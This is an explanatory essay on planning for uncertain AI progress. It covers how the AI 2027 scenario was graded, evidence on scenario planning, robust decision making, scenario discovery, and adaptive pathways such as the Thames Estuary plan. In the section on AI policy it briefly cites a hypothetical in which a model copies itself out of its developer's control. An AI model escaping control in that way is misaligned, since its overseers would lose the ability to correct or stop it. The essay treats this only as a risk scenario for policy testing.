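| Leading company's yearly revenue rate in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The benchmark result is worse than it may look, because the best score was already 72 per cent when the scenario was written. The scenario forecast a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the speed predicted by the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the speed shown in the published graph, which contained an error. The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025.

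The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting each prediction equally gives 75 per cent, while averaging by category gives about 58 to 66 per cent. The authors preferred the lower figure because they thought computing power was a poor guide to what AI could do.

They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. In the story, AI agents are unreliable, fail in funny ways and have few regular users, while more specialised agents start to change programming. This is a fair description of 2025. They admit that some other predictions were easy, and their account of how developers train models to follow a written list of principles was already true when they published it.

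Forecasters who grade their own predictions have a reason to be lenient. In this case they reported their errors, including the one in the graph, and the spreadsheet with the numbers is public. But vague wording still left room for lenient grading. For example, the story says that companies would update models "frequently". One reader, who had taken this to mean every day or week, gave that prediction a B− to B.

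By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had regraded the story and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. It also reported a larger miss. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, and the project believes it would have heard if this had happened. Some of the related numbers were about right, including a gap of roughly half a year between the best Chinese and American models.

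### Changes of date

In the story, AI takes over programming 21 months after April 2025 and becomes superintelligent after about 33 months. At 65 per cent of that speed, these events would take about 32 and 51 months, which puts them in late 2027 and mid-2029. The revised forecast also allows for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

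This calculation assumes that the world is following the scenario's path, but more slowly. The assumption is plausible for computing power or revenue, which grow along a curve. It makes little sense for the Chinese government's decision, which does not happen gradually. So the method can correct a scenario's timing but not its form.

The forecasts moved later over 2025, then earlier. When the story came out, co-author Eli Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks was 2031, and by January 2026 he had moved it to 2035. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns a nearer milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In three months, Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI was managing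 longer coding tasks than they had expected.

In November 2026 they moved much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at under 4 per cent. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers that it would prefer to the best human ones.

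The dates alone are not enough to conclude that the story was right after all, or that its authors change their minds too readily.

The estimate behind the latest change comes from a single report, and METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The sequence still shows that an official should put little weight on any one date. A plan made in January that assumed 2035 would have looked badly out of date by November.

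Newspapers have made the changes in forecasts harder to follow. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several press reports for substantial errors, including one with a headline about an expert who "delays" the possible destruction of humanity. A scenario with a year in its title encourages people to read that year as a scheduled date, even if a footnote carefully explains the difference between the most likely year and the median.

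### Do scenarios improve judgement?

A scenario might help people think better whether or not it comes true, but researchers have rarely tested this. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature and found only three experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students.

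Two of the three studies reached opposite results about confidence. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast figures that mattered to a strategic question of their choice, such as a firm's market share, and give a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after working with scenarios, which planners would welcome because people's ranges are usually too narrow. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology undergraduates forecast such things as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

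Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question twice. They also knew more about their subject than Kuhn and Sniezek's students did about theirs. A scenario may make people who already have a view less sure of it and give a ready-made view to people who have none, but two experiments are too few to show this.

In the remaining experiment, from 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Students who used scenarios also rated their own decisions more highly. The framing result is encouraging, but the ratings are weak evidence, since people who have put effort into a method tend to think well of the result.

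Phadnis and colleagues studied experts advising on real decisions. American transport agencies planning for the next 30 years invited shippers, hauliers, officials and academics to one-day workshops on which roads, railways and ports to invest in. A few days beforehand, each expert recommended for or against each investment and said how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each group.

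In the morning each group discussed its own scenario. Every expert divided 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be in that future, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again. In the afternoon the groups explained their votes to one another, looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none, and answered the questions a final time.

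The experts changed many of their answers, but their overall confidence stayed almost the same. At a state transport department, 55 per cent of the 343 paired answers changed between the first and last questionnaires. The number of "highly certain" answers went from 158 to 157. At an ocean port, 69 per cent of 285 answers changed, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

Experts tended to change their views in line with the scenario they had worked with in the morning. At the port, 63 per cent of changed views on investments that the group had found useful in its scenario became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed views. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69 per cent of changed views became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had started out certain were about half as likely to change their answers as the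 rest.

At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from paying for specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside for a whole category. The experts chose specific projects 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. The second most flexible option's share of answers rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

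This last result is the most interesting for someone who expects a large change of unknown form, because flexible investments are worth more when the future is less certain. But the experts may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted, since they had just spent a day on uncertain futures and the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible. Some of the changed answers must also be ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely answer the same questionnaire identically twice. There was no control group to show how many, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited.

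Inconsistency is a weaker explanation for why views moved towards the scenario each expert had studied, although group discussion may have contributed. Such a shift is an improvement only if the scenario deserves the added weight. The organisers assigned the scenarios at random, so two equally knowledgeable port managers could leave the morning session with different views of the same railway because they had read different brochures. The afternoon session is meant to correct this, but people who read only one scenario, as most readers of *AI 2027* did, get no such correction.

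Scenarios can also make numerical forecasts worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that giving people best-case and worst-case accounts of future demand for a product could harm both their demand forecasts and their production decisions. Demand for an established product is far from deeply uncertain, because past sales are usually a good guide, so a shop manager with three years of sales figures is probably better off forecasting without scenarios.

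A 2001 field study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may be better able to afford planning departments.

### The trouble with vivid detail

Critics of scenarios have a more basic objection, based on probability theory. Adding a detail can never make a story more likely, because the whole story is true only if every detail is. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given all the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Yet detail makes a story easier to imagine, and people tend to think things are more probable when they can easily imagine them.

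Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even to people who work on forecasting. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of participants at an international congress on forecasting how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

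Philip Tetlock, who studied the accuracy of political experts for two decades, found that scenario exercises could produce a similar distortion. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists to divide broad possibilities, such as the break-up of Canada, into increasingly specific paths. As they did so, they found each path more believable, until the probabilities they gave all the possibilities added up to well over 100 per cent. Open-minded experts who drew on many different ideas were usually better forecasters, but they were also more prone to this error because they could imagine each path so well.

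If officials with a fixed budget work through five vivid futures and come to think each is 40 per cent likely, their probabilities add up to 200 per cent, and they will overspend on whichever future they discussed most recently. The same tendency to judge vivid futures as more likely may help to explain why the "wildcards" of 2023 stayed wildcards, since they had only a few lines each while the five main scenarios had full narratives.

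### Testing plans without predicting

Defenders of scenario planning reply that the objection does not apply, because the British scenarios have no probabilities to inflate and are meant to reveal weaknesses in a plan. An engineer may test a bridge by parking a line of fully loaded lorries on it, in an arrangement that ordinary traffic will never produce, and a crack that appears is still a real crack. Similarly, the invented benefits department would learn that it had no alternative supplier, which would be true whether or not any part of Transformation Economy happened.

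I think this reply succeeds for finding weaknesses and fails for deciding which ones to fix.

 

Repairs cost money, and no department can afford to guard against every imaginable future. Suppose the right to change supplier costs £2 million and would save £50 million, but only in a future like Transformation Economy. It is worth buying if the chance of such a future is above 4 per cent. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 10 or 30 per cent can still agree to buy it. They still need to judge whether the chance is above 4 per cent, and a vivid story could convince them that it is when the true chance is 1 per cent.

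Once officials have found the weakness, they can limit how much the story's vividness distorts their estimate by putting the story aside and estimating the chance of any future in which the supplier could exploit the department. That chance is much higher than the chance that Transformation Economy comes true in every detail.

The bridge defence does not apply to *AI 2027*, because it was meant to be accurate. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that a story this concrete can show only one of many possible futures. They argue that it is still worth writing because a complete story forces its writers to notice questions they would otherwise skip, and because definite claims let others check later who was right. The grading supports the second point, since nobody could have discovered that the Chinese government's intervention was missing if the story had said only that competition between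 countries would intensify.

Another weakness of the British set is that it contains only five futures, and leaving out probabilities does not fix this. A plan that works in all five may still fail in one of the 27 combinations the team rejected, or in a mixture like the one that arrived in 2026, when a few companies dominated and freely available models were close behind. Experts chose the five futures before any official had a plan to test, so they could not pick the ones most harmful to a particular plan. Analysts can instead start with a plan and have a computer search thousands of futures for those in which it fails.

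## Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding the conditions under which a plan goes wrong and then improving the plan. Lempert and colleagues set out the procedure in 2003, partly because scenario planning offered no systematic way to compare policies. Lempert explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

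### The procedure

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on the question of what governments should do now so that the world can grow richer over the twenty-first century without ruining its environment. They used a simple model and did not intend the result as advice.

Analysts start by making four lists:

- goals, the measures by which the people involved would judge a result;
- options, the actions that decision makers can take now;
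- uncertainties, the things that will affect the result and that decision makers cannot control;
- relationships, the ways in which options and uncertainties combine to produce a result.

In the demonstration, the goals were income, length of life and environmental quality. The team scored every result in four ways, because someone who cares only about living standards in rich countries would rank the same futures differently from someone who counts the whole world and its environment. The options were policies to speed up cleaner technology. The uncertainties included economic growth, the cost of cutting pollution, the resilience of the environment and the competence of future governments.

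The relationships go into a computer model that Lempert and colleagues call a scenario generator. It only has to produce a wide range of plausible futures, unlike an engineer's model of an aircraft, which has to predict how the aircraft will fly. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one, since people can remove the impossible ones later.

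The computer then runs each option through the futures, and the analysts calculate its regret in each:

regret of a plan in a future = result of the best available plan in that future − result of this plan

Analysts sometimes divide a plan's regret, the amount by which its result falls short of the best plan's, by the best plan's result, because missing out on £1 million matters more when the best plan would have earned £2 million than when it would have earned £1 billion.

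One option, No Increase, required both rich and poor countries to keep their pollution from growing faster than their output after 2010. It had low regret in nearly all the futures the team first examined. The team then ran a computer search for its worst future, starting from 500 random points. In the future the search found, poor countries' economies could have grown by 7.5 per cent a year, but cutting their pollution cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and the target destroyed their growth. On the measure covering the whole world and its environment, No Increase scored minus 7 per cent. A plan with a strict target for only the rich countries scored 6 per cent, so No Increase had a regret of 13 points.

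Next, the analysts revise the plan. The new version, Safety Valve, kept the target but let governments relax it whenever meeting it cost more than 1 per cent of GDP. The computer found futures in which this version also failed. In the worst, pollution caused waves of epidemics in poor countries whose leaders gave no weight to health. Lempert and colleagues call this future perverse and think participants in a real study might reject it, but they add that perverse things sometimes happen.

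No plan is likely to succeed in every future, so the last step is to ask how likely its failures would have to be before another plan became the better choice. The team tested Safety Valve in 2,278 futures and found high regret in 51. In those 51, the best alternative on average was a plan whose targets governments had to meet whatever the cost. Each plan's average regret is:

average regret = (2,227 × R₁ + φ × 51 × R₂) / (2,227 + φ × 51)

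Here R₁ is the plan's average regret in the 2,227 futures where Safety Valve succeeds, R₂ is its average regret in the 51 where Safety Valve fails, and φ (phi) is how many times more likely each of the 51 is than each of the others. The two plans have equal expected regret when φ is nearly 10, which gives the 51 failing futures a combined probability of about 19 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of such a future at 3 per cent and someone who puts it at 12 per cent can therefore both support Safety Valve without settling who is right.

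### Average results and worst regret

A small example with invented numbers shows how regret can lead to a different choice from the usual calculation of averages.

A large change may take form A, B or C. Each form has a specialised plan that yields 90 if that form occurs and 10 if it does not. A general plan yields 55 in every case. Officials think A is the most likely form, at 45 per cent, so they compare the plan for A with the general plan.

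The plan for A yields 0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 10 = 46 on average, which is less than the general plan's 55. Its worst regret is 80, which occurs under B or C, when it yields 10 and the matching plan would have yielded 90. The general plan has a regret of 35 in every case, so it is better on both counts. The plan for A has the higher average only if the chance of A is above about 56 per cent, because 90p + 10(1 − p) equals 55 when p is 0.5625.

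Now suppose that the general plan yields only 40.

| Plan | Yield if A occurs | Yield if B or C occurs | Average yield, with A at 45% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised plan for A | 90 | 10 | 46 | 80 |
| General plan | 55 | 55 | 55 | 35 |
| Weaker general plan | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The specialised plan now has the higher average, 46 against 40, but the general plan still has the smaller worst regret, 50 against 80, so the choice depends on which measure officials use.

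This disagreement arises because the officials who minimise the worst regret ignore how likely it is. They would choose the weaker general plan even if A were 99 per cent likely, when the specialised plan would yield 89 on average. The use of regret does not itself cause the disagreement, because if the officials averaged the regrets, the specialised plan would win again, with an average regret of 0.55 × 80 = 44 against 50 for the general plan.

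This case for averages assumes that the officials can trust their probabilities. The specialised plan has a higher average than the weaker general plan only if the chance of A is above 37.5 per cent. If the officials estimate 45 per cent and are eight points too high, they will choose the wrong plan, and forecasters of AI progress have often been wrong by more than that. Someone who prefers averages could still reply that if an outcome valued at 10 would be a disaster, the officials should give it a lower value.

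Which plan has the smallest worst regret also depends on which other plans are on the list. Without the specialised plans for B and C, the best available result in those futures is the general plan's 40. The plan for A then has a worst regret of 30, while the general plan's is still 50, so the choice switches from the general plan to the plan for A.

Lempert and colleagues repeat warnings about the rule from the statistician L. J. Savage, whose work is its source. The rule can give far too much weight to unlikely disasters. In a group, one person's view counts as much as a view shared by a hundred people, and members can get their way by lying about what they expect. Ranking plans by their worst result instead of their worst regret is often too conservative, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics.

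Robust decision making uses regret more loosely. Lempert and colleagues look for plans with small regret across most futures, then examine the exceptions and ask what someone would have to believe to choose a different plan. In the example, they would give the officials the 37.5 per cent threshold. If all the estimates of A's probability lie between 40 and 60 per cent, the officials can agree on the specialised plan. If the estimates run from 20 to 60 per cent, the officials know that they disagree about whether A's probability is above the threshold, and a better general plan may be worth designing.

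### Scenario discovery

Planners usually want to know what a plan's failures have in common, but a search for the worst future finds only one failure, which may be atypical. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes scenario discovery as using algorithms to find the sets of plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable results. Bryant and Lempert published a full account in 2010, and EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* works through their original data, so readers can repeat the analysis on a laptop.

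Suppose analysts run the benefits department's proposed ten-year contract for an American AI system through 1,000 futures. They vary factors such as the supplier's price, the share of decisions that staff must recheck and the number of claims. They count a future as a failure if the contract costs more than the department's current way of working, and they find 200 failures.

The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains all 1,000 futures. At each step it removes a thin slice from one side of the box, such as the futures with the lowest prices. It chooses the slice whose removal most increases the proportion of failures among the remaining futures. After many steps, the box might contain only futures in which the supplier raises its price by more than 40 per cent and staff must recheck more than a quarter of the decisions.

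Two measures show how good a description this is:

- coverage is the share of all the failures that are inside the box;
- density is the share of the futures inside the box that are failures.

Suppose there are 200 failures in all, and a box contains 150 futures, 120 of which are failures. Its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, is 120/200, or 60 per cent. Its density, the share of its futures that are failures, is 120/150, or 80 per cent. More peeling might leave 80 futures, of which 76 are failures, raising density to 95 per cent but reducing coverage to 38 per cent. The analysts and officials have to choose a compromise. They also want a box with limits on only a few inputs, because one with limits on nine is hard to remember. They can run PRIM again on the failures that the first box missed.

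CART, an alternative to PRIM, divides all the futures into separate regions. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often does better on coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

A box like this avoids some of the problems with vivid stories because it has only two conditions, and both matter to the contract. An official can ask how likely those conditions are without picturing the rest of the world in 2030.

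Planners can then test other plans against the same conditions. According to Uncertain Futures, a website on these methods, analysts did this for California's 2013 water plan.

### The Colorado River

Water planners have used robust decision making more seriously than anyone else. The Colorado River supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States, and the law promises more water than it may be able to deliver. A 1922 agreement gives 15 million acre-feet a year to seven states, and a 1944 treaty gives another 1.5 million to Mexico. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

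In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's big dams, began the Colorado River Basin Study. Planners had traditionally made one projection of demand and assumed that the river would behave as it had in the past. For this study, they took river flows from historical records, evidence of the ancient climate and climate models, and combined them with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate. They used the bureau's existing planning model to simulate each of the resulting 23,508 futures, month by month, up to 2060.

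One goal was to keep the water level in Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, above 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery showed that current management tended to miss this goal when the river's long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. Both conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so the officials could hardly dismiss them as artifacts of a climate model.

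The states then compared four packages of measures, such as saving water, reusing wastewater and removing salt from seawater. In the simulations, managers added measures only as reservoir levels and river flows dropped. In futures where the river dried, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost about $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more weight on the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well.

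Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years*, report that saving water in cities, saving water on farms and desalinating groundwater were consistently effective. The states then developed the low-regret measures first, without having to agree on how much the climate would change, although they still had to argue about money.

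Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, later calculated the regret of several plans, measured by how much more water each would have needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Making no changes did worst when the river was low, and taking every measure at once did worst when it was high. Plans that added measures as conditions changed performed more evenly, but none was best in all conditions. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in the river was about 30 per cent or more, nothing on the states' list was likely to be enough, and the states would need larger changes such as water markets.

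It is difficult to say how much the study helped, because no one can know whether the states would have prepared less without it. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the drought of the following decade as unexpectedly long and severe, although the study's futures had included long droughts. The 23,508 futures left out some responses, as Bloom's result shows, but they gave seven governments with opposing interests a common description of the risks they faced.

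### Can decision makers use the results?

A description that meets an algorithm's criteria may be useless to an official. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments and a set of interviews that tested this.

The experiments tested an improvement to the boxes, which ordinarily put a separate limit on each input. A limit on a combination of inputs can describe the failures more accurately and more simply. In the benefits example, the contract might fail whenever the supplier's price rise and the cost of extra staff together exceed a certain amount. Participants preferred these descriptions, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. Two costs are easy to add together, but a limit that mixes cost with the number of appeals would mean little to most people.

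In the interviews, experts compared scenarios written by people with scenarios found by a computer. They thought the written ones were easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover, while the computer's scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing between options.

These findings are preferences and impressions, and Parker and colleagues did not test whether discovered scenarios led anyone to make better choices. One of the researchers, Lempert, also helped invent the method. The findings are still believable because they are mixed. They suggest that a ministry could begin a discussion with written scenarios and end it with discovered ones.

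### Robust decision making for AI policy

Robust decision making seems well suited to AI policy, which is deeply uncertain. The full procedure uses a model to test several plans across thousands of futures, calculates the regret of each plan and searches for the conditions under which plans fail. As of December 2026, hardly anyone has carried it out for an AI policy. Most published work argues for the method or proposes using it.

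*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most direct argument. Leading developers publish safety policies that list the model abilities that will trigger stricter safeguards. Mengesha credits these policies with firm commitments and clear thresholds, but they treat each hazard separately, focus mainly on the company itself and assume that prevention will work. Mengesha doubts that they would be adequate if, for example, a cyberattack disabled the safety systems of biology laboratories, or if a model copied itself out of its developer's control but could not improve itself, leaving it unclear how serious the situation was. Robust decision making would test the policies against hundreds of such futures.

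Mengesha also explains why companies have not done this themselves. Preparing for failure benefits society as a whole, but the company that slows down or keeps spare capacity pays the cost. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power grids and similar systems, and government agencies would each file what they would do in every scenario, when they would do it and with what resources. The authority could then find gaps, such as two agencies counting on the same team of engineers. The registry would be useful, but it is closer to scenario planning than to robust decision making, because somebody would still have to write each scenario and it would include no search for failures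 the panel had not thought of.

Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk post, have proposed building the models. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series, introduces the methods to AI governance researchers and explains how simulations could help them find policies that do well on several goals at once. *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, by Jonas, Echo and colleagues, describes a planned "sandbox" for simulating AI policies. Neither work reports a tested policy.

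Several recent papers come close to robust decision making. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains the theory of minimizing worst-case regret and notes that one option is rarely best in every state of the world. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments cannot base their plans on a single forecast of AI progress up to 2030. It proposes controls that governments would revise as evidence came in, but does not test them in a simulation. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses simulation, one element of the method, to assess AI policies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) urge the United States to avoid strategic disaster and keep its options open whatever course advanced AI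 takes. They intend this strategy to be robust and support it by argument.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), a formal model of how fast three competing companies develop dangerous AI, shows that the field still has far to go. Its main case takes several figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance falls to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper presents these as illustrative judgements, not estimates. It recalculates the main results with a 25 per cent risk and with periods of 9 to 36 months, and varies the other inputs one at a time.

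Changing one input at a time is much better than a single run, but it can miss failures that happen only when two things go wrong together. Five inputs that can each be low, middling or high have 243 combinations. Starting with every input at middling and changing one at a time covers 11 of them. Robust decision making involves sampling across all the combinations and looking for a pattern in the failures.

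Robust decision making could also test advice that people now take on trust, such as the claim by Sarma and colleagues that plans for difficult AI scenarios often serve well in easier ones. On the Colorado River, the plan that prepared for the worst by building everything had the highest regret in wet years. An analysis of AI policies might find a similar problem, perhaps with a large emergency staff that had nothing to do if progress slowed, or it might find that the staff were useful anyway.

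### Does the set of futures hide probabilities?

A Bayesian might object that analysts who spread futures evenly over a range have implicitly assumed a probability distribution. Suppose the benefits contract fails whenever the supplier raises its price by more than 80 per cent. If the analysts try price rises from 0 to 100 per cent, the contract fails in 20 per cent of the futures. If they try 0 to 200 per cent, it fails in 60 per cent, though only the range has changed. Coverage and density can also change with the sample, so a density of 80 per cent does not mean an 80 per cent chance of failure.

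Lempert and colleagues would reply that the share of failures was never meant to be a forecast. The analysts should instead report that the contract fails if the price rises by more than 80 per cent, which is true whichever range they try. The officials consider probabilities at the end, when they ask whether such a rise is likely enough to justify another plan. If reliable probabilities exist, the analysts can use them from the start.

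This answers most of the objection, but analysts still have to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Lempert and colleagues began with 5,000 futures for Safety Valve and threw out more than half because the populations looked implausible. A different limit on plausibility might have changed the 51 failures. They stated their limits, so a critic could change them and run the test again. That is harder to do with a probability that an expert has produced from experience.

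### Can the method work without a trusted model?

Hydrologists have a century of measurements of the Colorado River and a good idea of how water moves through a reservoir, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI affects jobs, crime or politics.

Using many models lets researchers choose a policy without agreeing on which model is right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes a climate study in which researchers built 100 model structures from the published literature. They worked out the best emissions policy for each structure, tested every policy in all the structures and chose the one with the smallest worst-case regret. This led to a policy that cuts emissions faster.

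AI researchers would find this hard to copy. Climate researchers have published models of this kind for decades, and the same physics constrains all of them. There are few models of AI's effects, and some share the same guesses. For example, one paper takes its risk figures from another group's worked example. A hundred variations on one guess would give a false sense of variety. If several institutes adopted the same base model, they would also share its mistakes.

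A 2016 study by Molina-Perez is a more encouraging precedent because it dealt with the spread of a technology. It tested seven policies for promoting clean energy in futures that combined 12 climate responses with 300 sets of assumptions about the technology, such as how productive research was and how easily poorer countries could adopt foreign inventions. These assumptions mattered as much as the climate did, and no policy was best in every future. An analyst could similarly vary assumptions about how quickly open AI models catch up with private ones. However, many of the harms that worry AI researchers have no measurable equivalent of energy prices or emissions.

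A weak model is also more useful for finding faults in a plan than for confirming that the plan will work. If the model shows that a plan collapses when two suppliers fail in the same week, officials can judge whether that could happen, and the accuracy of the rest of the model hardly matters. But if a plan succeeds in 10,000 simulated futures, that result is only as reliable as the range of futures the model can produce. A ministry could therefore start with small decisions. To test the benefits contract, it needs the costs of staff, software and mistakes, but not a theory of how AI will change society.

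### What if the model leaves out the form that arrives?

This objection is most serious for anyone who expects a large change of unknown form. A computer can combine in millions of ways the uncertainties that people list, but it cannot add one that they missed, just as forecasters cannot answer a question that nobody asked.

Lempert and colleagues tried to deal with this by presenting the case for Safety Valve to a group of RAND experts in different fields and asking for surprises that would defeat it. The group suggested a sudden advance in clean technology, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in a virtual world and care about nothing that matters to people today. The team added each one to the model, and Safety Valve still did fairly well. With the technology surprise, it had high regret in 61 of 2,264 futures, and another plan became better if each of those futures was about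 five times likelier than the others, rather than nearly ten.

The test was fair but mild. Lempert and colleagues admit that with more time, or more willingness to change the model, the experts could have found surprises that cast real doubt on the plan. The surprises also had to fit the model, so the epidemic became a doubling of death rates between 2030 and 2050.

That simplification has an advantage, because a doubled death rate could stand for any disease, including one nobody has heard of. Modellers who describe a future by its effects and leave the cause open can cover some forms of change they could not have named, though they still have to think of the effect. For an AI policy, they might include a month without the main cloud provider and leave open whether an attack, a legal dispute or a faulty update caused it.

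In the example, the general plan yields 55 under each of the three listed forms, A, B and C. If the change takes a fourth form, D, the plan might yield 55 or 5, and the officials could not have told which from the table.

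## Plans with signposts and triggers

Officials who cannot foresee every form a change might take can still choose what to do first and agree in advance when to do something else. They need signposts to watch and triggers, the signpost levels at which they will act. In the Colorado River simulations, managers who added measures only as reservoirs fell were following such a plan. The hard part is leaving enough time to act after a signpost changes.

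### First actions and later options

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues worked out the best-known version of the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) and tried it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners first define success in measurable terms. For the delta, success meant no floods, water shortages at most about once in ten years, and no harm to nature over the next 100 years. Planners then test today's arrangements in a range of futures, list actions that might help where those arrangements fall short, and work out when each action would stop being enough.

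Haasnoot and colleagues call that moment the action's sell-by date. It depends on how fast conditions change. A dike that can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise might last 100 years if the sea rises slowly and 50 if it rises faster. A rough date is good enough, such as "in about 50 years, and not before 40".

Planners then draw the actions as lines on something like a metro map. Each line ends where its action stops working, and interchanges show where planners can switch to another. In the researchers' illustration, the present policy fails after four years and there are four possible replacements. Actions A and D work for the whole century in every scenario. Action B works for only about five more years, after which planners must switch to another action. Action C works for the whole century in all but one scenario, in which they would also have to switch. If B is cheap, it might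 still suit planners who expect to know much more in five years. C is a risk, but planners know which actions they could switch to if it fails. Whichever they choose, they commit now only to the first action and to whatever keeps the later ones possible.

The map is most useful for spotting choices that rule out others. The IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, stores fresh water for dry summers. As the sea rises, managers could raise the lake's level so that surplus water still drains out by gravity, or keep the level as it is and install much larger pumps. If they choose the pumps, they give up the option of storing extra water by raising the lake in spring. The map can help them notice this before they buy the pumps.

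Finally, planners choose signposts and triggers and prepare a response to each. A response can be anything from a small correction to rethinking the whole plan.

The Dutch example is a heavily simplified illustration. Haasnoot and colleagues assumed, for instance, that the climate and economy would change at a steady rate. They also accept that it is very hard to prove that a planning method works, because no one can observe the same country under two different plans. The longest real trial is probably the one on the Thames.

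### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that staff can raise across the river in east London to hold back a storm tide. Together with 330 kilometres of walls, embankments and smaller gates, it protects 1.42 million people. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its first plan for the estuary to the end of the century. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, staff track ten indicators, including sea level, the state of the walls, and the number of people and homes at risk. They check these every five years and update the plan every ten.

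The number of times the barrier closes each year is an especially useful signpost. Staff close it when a tide threatens to overtop the walls upstream. Every closure takes time away from maintenance and holds up ships, so the agency set a limit of 50 a year on average. Higher walls upstream would let more high tides pass safely without a closure, so when closures approach the limit, that is a signal to raise the walls. Counting floods would be a much worse signpost, because the warning would come only after London had flooded.

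The agency's rule for revising the plan is to keep the planned heights of the walls and move the dates, and to consider a different set of defences only if the projections change a great deal. By the time of the review there was reason to move the dates. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018.

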